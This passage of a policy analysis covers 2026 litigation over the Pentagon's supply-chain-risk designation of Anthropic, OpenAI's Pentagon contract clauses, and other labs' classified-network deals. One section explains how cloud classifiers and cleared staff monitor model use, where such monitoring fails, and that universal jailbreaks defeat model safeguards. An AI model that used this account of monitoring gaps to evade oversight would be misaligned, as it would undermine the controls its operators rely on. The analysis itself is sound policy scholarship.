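Lin then applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that exceed an official's authority, skip a required step or lack a reasoned basis. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic was the easiest part to decide, because the government admitted that no statute authorised it. The government argued that the court should assume Hegseth had not meant it. Lin disagreed because he had written "effective immediately" and had not withdrawn the order, and because the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

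On the Section 3252 designation, Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms would give it an "operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that the definition concerns covert acts and hacks by an adversary. Openly insisting on a contract term, even stubbornly, is quite different. If that counted, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant, and the limits Congress put in the statute would mean very little.

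She also found several failures of procedure:

- Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any.
- He sent six identical notices to congressional committees and left out the explanation that Congress requires.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

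The government argued that these errors were harmless, meaning that the result would have been the same without them. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done if it had received a proper explanation.

The court also found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on the president's instruction. Five others had taken only provisional steps, so Anthropic lost its administrative claim against them.

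Only Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim failed completely. The company argued that no statute or constitutional power allowed the president to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin found this argument insufficient because Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes in passing without claiming a violation of any of them, and under Supreme Court precedent an allegation that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. She instead blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no hearing. A future president who gave a neutral reason and followed a fair procedure might be able to defend a similar order.

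Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, accepted that courts should review national security claims. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". He wrote that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier it depends on. Although this is a serious objection to leaving Anthropic's models in weapons programmes, it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to remove them.

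### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic from the start. According to its docket history, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

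The judges' questions at the hearing on 19 May suggested how the court would eventually rule. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

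Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, and Rao joined it. The main question was what "manipulate" means. The word appears twice in Section 4713, once in the list of things a person might do to a product and once in the list of effects on how the product works. Anthropic argued that Congress meant acts done with bad motives, since the surrounding words include "sabotage" and "maliciously". According to National Law Review, the majority held that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

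On that reading, Anthropic's ordinary work qualifies, because training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how Claude functions. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

Ignoring motives makes practical sense. If software fails during an attack, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger whether the supplier intended sabotage or acted on conscience. Courts and defence officials are also poorly placed to judge a company's sincerity.

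The statute's wording is less decisive. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. But a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers things similar to those before it, and openly designing your own product is not much like sabotage. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

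The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic can enforce its usage limits technically. Lin treated the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as purely contractual, on the grounds that Anthropic cannot enforce them technically. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On that view, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage".

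Both descriptions can be accurate, because Lin was describing models already installed and Katsas was describing the training of the next ones. The government had dropped its claim about deployed models in this case too. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Lin had considered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the same operation, and found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with military operations. The majority did not need such a basis because it required only a risk, not a hostile plan.

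Anthropic's constitutional claims failed as well. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 allows an agency to exclude a vendor before giving it notice and a chance to respond when there is an urgent national security interest, which Hegseth had declared.

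The urgency is open to doubt because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic had already complained that it had to keep supplying the military for months while contractors could not use its products. An official could still reasonably want to stop new uses at once and phase out old ones slowly.

### A contractor that refuses one lawful use

Henderson thought the majority had turned a law against sabotage by foreign adversaries into a way to pressure American suppliers. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had intended the law to be used this way against a company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

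Suppose a company sells translation software to the Pentagon and openly refuses one lawful use. The software will not process conversations between people inside the United States, even when a court has approved the surveillance. If the company has programmed this refusal into the product, the majority's definition covers it quite easily, despite the company's openness and good motives. The company counts as "any person", and it has manipulated the product's design, which denies the Pentagon a function.

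The company would be in a somewhat better position if the software could translate anything and the refusal existed only in the contract, because the company would not have altered how the product works. But the statute covers the risk that someone *may* manipulate a product, and a company that supplies updates could add the refusal to the software later. The majority reasoned similarly about future versions of Claude. The company could offer the Pentagon control over updates, but the Pentagon already had such control over new Claude models, and Anthropic still lost.

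Neither version of the company would be a supply chain risk under Lin's reading of Section 3252, because the company is not an adversary and is not hiding anything.

The majority's definition also has no obvious limit. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, which also denies users a function, and other developers train refusals into their models too. The remaining protection for suppliers is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority upheld Hegseth's findings on both points and treated weighing a new technology's risks as his responsibility. Whether a supplier is excluded therefore depends largely on the judgment of the official who wants its restriction removed.

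CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had supported Anthropic in the case. But National Law Review also advised contractors that agencies might now use Section 4713 against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

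### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit attributed the difference to the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", which implies hostile or subversive conduct, while Section 4713 covers "any person". A supplier can meet one definition but not the other, so the rulings are compatible on this point.

The two decisions are harder to reconcile on the First Amendment. Legally, the courts reviewed different acts. Lin's case included the president's order and Hegseth's post, with their hostile language, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 designation. Neither court's decision binds the other. But Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day in the same dispute, and it would be strange if he had meant to punish speech with only one of them. One of the courts is probably wrong about his motive, though both judgments remain in force.

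The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction still prevents other agencies from enforcing the president's order, and contractors can use Claude for commercial customers. An article on Mondaq told contractors after the August ruling that the designation was "no longer in effect". That was true only of the Section 3252 designation, so contractors could not safely rely on it for Pentagon work.

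Some assurances the government gave in California have the same limitation. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said that contractors could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The department was describing what Section 3252 covers, so contractors cannot safely assume that the same exception applies under Section 4713.

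### Choosing another vendor and punishing one

The Pentagon remains free to buy its AI from another supplier, and both sides accepted this throughout. A customer does not need a finding of sabotage to choose a supplier with more convenient terms.

The government's best reason for doing more than ending the Pentagon's own contract with Anthropic is that Claude could still reach the Pentagon inside another company's product. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this worry in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Her second point is not entirely convincing, because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include some versions of Claude.

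The Justice Department said in the California case that the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude, even as a programming tool, without relying on the Section 3252 designation. If the Pentagon can write such a condition into its contracts, it can keep Claude out of subcontractors' military work without officially calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

In Lin's view, the government went beyond choosing its suppliers and began punishing one when it interfered with business unrelated to its own purchases and tried to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the stated reason for the exclusion. It reasoned that the Pentagon can bar a supplier from the department's whole supply chain for refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential, and that the supplier's public complaints do not turn the exclusion into retaliation.

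Officials choose which reasons to state, so a court that relies on the stated reason may miss the real one. Much of Anthropic's evidence of retaliation came from voluntary social media posts. A more careful administration could exclude a company for the same motives but cite only the contract term, leaving a court with little evidence of retaliation. Lin's approach has a weakness too, because a supplier that expects to lose a negotiation could criticise the government loudly and then describe any consequence as retaliation. Her focus on the scope of the punishment reduces this problem, since a government that only changes suppliers can defend its decision much more easily.

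### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October. Federal appeals courts normally decide cases in panels of three judges, but the full court can replace a panel's decision if a majority of its active judges vote to take the case.

The government opposed the request on 18 November. It was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are few for a forecast, and appeals courts refuse most requests of this kind.

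Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, contractors will probably have to keep Claude out of Pentagon work in the meantime. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, which would stay in force during a rehearing unless the judges lifted it or the Pentagon withdrew it.

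## OpenAI's negotiated contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI negotiated its agreement with the Pentagon in about three days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted Emil Michael the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and they had a framework within 24 hours, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed the agreement, which extended its 2025 prototype deal to classified networks and included the "all lawful" standard that Anthropic had refused.

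OpenAI nevertheless said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, that it had kept three red lines, which ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. As evidence, it published two paragraphs of the contract, and it added two sentences on 2 March after customers and its own staff objected. The rest of the contract is still mostly secret.

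### The February clauses

The contract's first published sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI therefore needs a specific clause to forbid any lawful use. The military sets its own operational requirements and many of the protocols, so these conditions probably restrict it very little.

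"Lawful" is also a looser standard than it sounds. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that a customer does not breach such a clause by doing something only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national security cases, and even fewer about new technology, so the legality of many uses is open to argument. Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

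Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore has no effect unless another rule already requires human control. *All Lawful Use*, an essay by anonymous authors who consulted a national security law expert, found no statute specifically about autonomous weapons. That leaves Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The condition in OpenAI's clause might therefore never be met.

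The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure. It bars the model from taking over decisions that existing rules require a human to approve. If no rule required a person to approve social credit scores, the clause would not prevent the Pentagon from automating them.

A more substantive sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, citing the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. This could keep an unreliable model out of a weapon. But the requirement tests whether the weapon performs as intended, so a weapon that reliably chose its own targets could pass.

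The second paragraph covers surveillance and lists rules the Pentagon already had to follow. When intelligence activities involve private information, the Pentagon must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It must also follow Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence gathering, and department directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".

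The paragraph then forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that any constraint would arguably take a programme outside this ban. For example, an office could limit its search to one city or one month. Records that anyone can buy may not count as "private information". The words "as consistent with these authorities" also seem to tie the ban to the laws the paragraph has just listed.

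OpenAI told The Verge that, in practice, nobody could use the system on Americans' data in "a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead the company's geopolitics team, replied that wording like this is not a complete prohibition.

The paragraph ends by excluding domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law" permit it. That act restricts the use of the military as police, so the exception allows whatever the law already allowed.

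### The March additions

By Monday 2 March OpenAI was under pressure from its customers. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent. *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to curb mass surveillance* (Kundu, 2026) quotes Altman admitting that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and saying that the new language he posted came "in addition to everything else". The February clauses, including "all lawful purposes", therefore remained.

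The first new sentence provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This improves on the February wording by dropping "unconstrained" and "private". But its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", has at least two plausible meanings. OpenAI can read it as explaining that the ban fits with existing law but applies independently of it, while a Pentagon lawyer can read it as limiting the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids.

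The word "intentionally" leaves room for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. An agency that taps a cable to find foreign communications knows it will also pick up those of Americans, but the Americans are not its target. The word also excuses carelessness. A law firm's chief executive, quoted in thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, was surprised that the ban did not at least cover recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent.

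The second new sentence is the strongest protection OpenAI has published. Under it, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said a ban on using commercial data for intelligence would go beyond current law if the parties carried it out in good faith.

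Carson then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. (He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) He had three arguments:

- FISA uses "surveillance" to mean intercepting communications, so analysing data the government has bought is not surveillance at all.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single search is neither. His example was asking who had gone to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York.
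- "The Department understands" may be weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something.

The first argument is probably the weakest. Buying records is never an interception, so on this reading the words about commercially acquired information would have no effect, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a contract meaningless. The third could easily favour OpenAI, because the phrase states what the Pentagon thought it was agreeing to. The argument about single searches is harder to answer, since the published text does not define tracking or monitoring.

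OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. If this limit is binding, it may protect Americans more than either sentence, because those agencies include some of the main buyers of bulk data. But OpenAI wrote only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" the limit, and the contract language OpenAI published does not include it.

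Carson did not believe the provision was in the contract, partly because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract rather than in a tweet.

Even a binding bar on use by intelligence agencies would have gaps. It would not cover U.S. Cyber Command, which is a military command, although the same officer has led both it and the NSA. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command at the time. OpenAI and the Pentagon can also agree to lift the bar at any time. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote that she would want to work with the NSA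 "if the right safeguards were in place".

### Buying location data on Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, then asks the model to find the Americans who attended certain protests and write a profile of each.

The law does not clearly forbid analysing Americans' data on a large scale, and Fortune (2026) called the legality of doing so "murky". A 2018 Supreme Court decision protects certain kinds of phone location data, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data in bulk and did not think it needed a warrant. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, this uncertainty mostly helps the customer.

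Under the February text, the office could probably go ahead if it could cite a foreign intelligence purpose. It could argue that the date range and the list of protests counted as constraints, and that openly sold records were not private. The foreign purpose requirement would be the main obstacle, but it applies only to "intelligence activities", so the office might try to describe the work as something else, such as protecting military bases.

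OpenAI's staff disagreed with this reading but had trouble supporting their own. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the agreement did not permit such analysis but could not point to a clause. Mulligan said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale, which the Defense Intelligence Agency's letter contradicts. She later conceded to Transformer that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying the data, but insisted that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

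Under the March text, the answer becomes "probably not". Writing profiles of people because they attended a protest is deliberate monitoring in any ordinary sense, and the office can no longer defend it by saying it bought the data. This protection also depends less on Pentagon policy, because the sentence names the conduct itself. But the office could still try Carson's single search. It could also look for foreign agents in the same records and keep whatever it happened to learn about Americans.

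It is odd that the Pentagon agreed to this limit. According to the New York Times, as relayed by Transformer, bulk commercial data was the biggest obstacle in the talks with Anthropic, and Michael wrote on Sunday 1 March that losing access to public databases would hurt military readiness. OpenAI published the new wording a day later. The Pentagon may read the sentence more narrowly than OpenAI does, or it may have objected more to Anthropic than to the limit.

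### A drone that picks its own target

In the second example, a drone sends live video to an OpenAI model in a data centre. The model identifies a vehicle as hostile and orders the drone to fire, and no person approves the shot.

The February text forbids this use of the model only if some rule requires human control. Such a rule is hard to find if the officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 have approved the drone and its tests have gone well. The Pentagon could then use the model this way without breaching the published clauses. OpenAI would have a stronger objection if the drone lacked that approval, but the Pentagon can waive the review or rewrite the directive.

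The March additions do not mention weapons. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, welcomed the new surveillance wording but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons and was not presented as doing so.

OpenAI's main answer is that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an "edge" device, meaning a computer inside the drone itself. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link, which is a large part of why armies want autonomy. But *All Lawful Use* objects that a model in the cloud can steer a drone just as a remote human pilot does. A cloud model steers the drone in this example. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the identifying and tracking of targets happens in the cloud anyway.

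If a soldier makes the final decision to fire, the published clauses restrict the Pentagon even less. The model could find and rank the targets, and the clauses would at most require testing.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen these limits by changing the rules. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so future use must still meet the current standards. Mulligan said the company had meant the law "applicable at the time the contract is signed".

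The published text supports this in only one place. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, so the Pentagon arguably has to keep testing to the 2023 standard even if it replaces the directive. The sentence on human control has no date and refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires. The surveillance paragraph gives the years of some statutes, but only to identify them, and Congress has amended FISA many times since 1978. The paragraph also refers to "applicable" directives, which most naturally means those in force when the Pentagon acts.

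*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about "lawful purposes", citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent for the view that such a phrase refers to the law in force when the contract is performed, not when it is signed. The expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* also thought OpenAI's interpretation highly unusual. A court might still accept that interpretation if the Pentagon shared it or an unpublished clause supported it, but Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended is not enough.

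If the law changed, the March sentence on purchased data would keep more of its force than the others, because it describes specific conduct and states that the Pentagon considers that conduct prohibited. The Pentagon could still argue that the words "consistent with applicable laws" also govern that sentence.

Tying the contract to the law as it stood in February 2026 would give OpenAI little protection, except against later rules that were even more permissive. By then, the law already let agencies buy location data, and the 2023 directive already allowed autonomous weapons with the right approvals.

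### What OpenAI can detect on a classified network

OpenAI relies at least as much on its own technology and staff as on the contract. It says it will deploy only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety stack and place security-cleared employees with the Pentagon. It claims this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

Cloud deployment gives OpenAI some advantages. If the Pentagon had its own copy of the model, it could remove the filters or retrain the model without OpenAI finding out. In the cloud, OpenAI can update its classifiers, smaller models that detect forbidden requests and can block them. OpenAI therefore has considerably more access to its deployed model than Anthropic had to Claude, as the California court described it.

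A classifier checks the text that goes into and comes out of the model. It could probably detect a request to profile thousands of people in Ohio, and because mass surveillance takes many requests, it could miss quite a few and still detect the pattern. It would have much more trouble determining whether the government had bought a table of coordinates or collected it under a court order. It also cannot detect what an analyst does with the answer, so a request to identify the vehicles in a video looks much the same whether a soldier or a weapon will act on the result.

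Users can also try to get around the filters. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it could find universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

The cleared staff can supply some of the missing context, because an engineer who helps build a system will usually know what it is for. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the 27 February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations.

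But the engineers are there to help the military use the product, and a few of them cannot watch a department with close to three million staff. *All Lawful Use* expresses doubt that the Pentagon would give the engineers a meaningful role in its most sensitive work. An engineer who found a violation could not lawfully publish classified details, and could discuss them only with people who had the right clearance.

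The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which might cover who reviews the classifiers' alerts and what happens next. The Pentagon blacked out that entire section before releasing the document.

### When the model refuses a lawful request

The contract allows the Pentagon to use the model for any lawful purpose and allows OpenAI to decide what the model refuses. These terms seem incompatible. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, asked which one takes precedence when the safety stack blocks a lawful use. This is probably the most important question about the agreement, and outsiders can't answer it without the unpublished text.

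Mulligan answered that the Pentagon did not mind refusals but did not want companies to govern military operations through a usage policy. Glover quotes her describing its position as "refuse whatever requests you want." She added that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. This is a fair point, because a filter can stop misuse before it happens, while a clause only gives the company grounds to object afterwards.

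The Pentagon had earlier asked for something different. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published part of a contract document that the outlet had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document described "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. Another document shows that both sides signed a version of the contract with the same number on 6 February.

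OpenAI said that the phrase came from a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also said that the phrase is in no active contract with the company. But some evidence suggests that the released document was the signed agreement. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, nothing in the release was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours.

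The lawyer later promised to send the correct document but did not say when. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining these models, but the Pentagon blacked out its text.

The phrase is probably not in force, since both parties deny that it is. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had proposed it. That is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", unless she meant only the final negotiations.

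The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" in Section 4713 makes OpenAI's position less secure, because OpenAI's safety stack also makes a model refuse tasks, and the company can update the stack while the military is using the system. The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement and may be satisfied with it, but if it changed its mind, it could use the same statute against OpenAI that it used against Anthropic.

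### Termination as the remedy

OpenAI has said publicly that, "as with any contract", it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen.

To use this remedy, OpenAI would first have to discover the violation. It would then need to show that the use was unlawful or, under the March wording, that the surveillance was deliberate. The Pentagon would presumably have a legal memorandum arguing the opposite. Finally, OpenAI would have to be willing to withdraw a model that soldiers were using, even though the Pentagon had just tried to drive its competitor out of government work for refusing a term.

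A smaller response, such as blocking one kind of request, would be much easier to use, but whether OpenAI has the right to do this depends on how the contract resolves Tillipman's question. OpenAI has not published the termination clause either, so it is unclear how much notice the company must give or whether it must keep supplying the model during a dispute.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

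Critics mainly claim that OpenAI presented existing law as new restrictions. A source told The Verge that every published term amounts to letting the military do whatever is technically legal. A State Department official seemed to agree, writing that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

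Rozenshtein saw two possible explanations. OpenAI might know that the red lines are "fake" and want them for public relations, or it might understand the contract differently than the Pentagon does. Rosen added that the two sides negotiated in a hurry and without congressional oversight, and that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

The critics are largely right about the February text. Apart from the dated testing requirement, its two paragraphs contain little, if anything, that the Pentagon did not already have to do. Their claim is too strong for the March text, which restricts the use of purchased data in a way that no general statute does.

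Mulligan replied for OpenAI that critics expected too much of a usage policy and wrongly assumed that one provision in one contract was Americans' only protection from mass surveillance. In her view, US law already prevents the worst outcomes, the contract makes the Pentagon name the laws that bind it, and the safety stack addresses much of the remaining risk.

OpenAI made the deal partly because it believes the military needs strong models as potential adversaries adopt AI too. It also said it wanted to ease the conflict between the Pentagon and AI companies, and it asked the government to offer every company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic. Altman said the technology was not ready for many uses, and that OpenAI would work out safeguards with the Pentagon step by step and would refuse unconstitutional orders.

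Some of the people closest to the deal were dissatisfied. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on 7 March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Decoder reports that Brown supported the revised wording but did not want people's safety to depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

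OpenAI's terms are vaguer than Anthropic's but give the company more ways to check compliance. Anthropic had two clear prohibitions but, by its own account, no special means of seeing whether the military obeyed them. OpenAI has some means of seeing what its model does, but it is unclear what it would be entitled to object to, especially on weapons.

### After March

It is unclear whether the March wording is in force. Altman wrote on 2 March that the parties were "going to amend" the deal, and the next day SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed an Axios report that nobody had formally signed the revision. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. He did not mention purchased data or the intelligence agencies, the two subjects OpenAI had added in March. No later amendment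 appears to be public.

The contract left some questions open, and on 2 March OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The group would include leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon seems to have since published a list of members, a meeting date or any conclusions.

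## Eight companies accept "lawful operational use"

On 1 May 2026, nine weeks after OpenAI signed its agreement, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. SpaceX now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models.

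The eight companies sell different things. OpenAI, Google and xAI develop frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mostly provide the cloud infrastructure that models run on. NVIDIA designs AI chips and backs Reflection, a young company. Michael told CNBC that the group would also bring in open-source models, a new effort for the department. Open models make usage terms harder to enforce because the customer has its own copy, which the developer cannot monitor.

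The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". GenAI.mil runs at level 5, for sensitive but unclassified information, and the May agreements cover levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that level 6 networks handle secret data and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Usage terms matter most on these networks. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), an unnamed source said that "all lawful use" was hardly relevant to unclassified work, because people there mostly want help with their slides.

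The Pentagon made the announcement before some of the contracts were complete, so some companies had apparently accepted the standard before settling their other terms. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. Oracle joined hours after the first press release. The Pentagon gave no deployment dates or prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether all eight had authorisation to operate on classified networks and that the Pentagon did not respond to questions.

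### What the public has seen of the contracts

The wording of the standard varies between sources. The Pentagon's release uses "lawful operational use", Oracle (2026) describes its own agreement as being for "lawful use", and press reports describe Google's contract as allowing "any lawful government purpose". A lawyer could argue that "operational" narrows the permission or that "government purpose" widens it beyond the military. The differences may also not matter, and outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contracts.

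Those contracts are mostly secret. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through its lawsuit, but many are heavily redacted, and they mainly concern the July 2025 prototype deals. Only one document, OpenAI's, covers work on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents from the other contractors.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, tried to get the text through Congress. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the full language of all eight agreements by 20 July, along with answers to questions such as these:

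- Are the terms the same for all eight companies, and if not, why not?
- Did the Pentagon offer any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic in February?
- Was OpenAI's language on 1 May the same as on 28 February?
- How did the terms that xAI accepted in February differ from the May terms?
- Why did the Pentagon choose Reflection, which had not publicly released any model?
- Do the contracts allow incidental, non-targeted surveillance?
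- How does the Pentagon compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular task?

The answer about OpenAI would help show whether the company's March additions ever took effect. If the language had not changed since 28 February, the sentence about purchased data was not in the contract. The question about narrower language matters to the whole dispute with Anthropic, because if another company received a limit that Anthropic could not get, the Pentagon's objection was at least partly to Anthropic itself. If no company received one, the Pentagon was applying a uniform rule, as it claims.

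### Google, from Maven to "any lawful government purpose"

Google once had stricter rules than Anthropic does now. In 2018 it worked as a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed that explicit pledge in February 2025. Five months later, Google accepted one of the Pentagon's four prototype awards.

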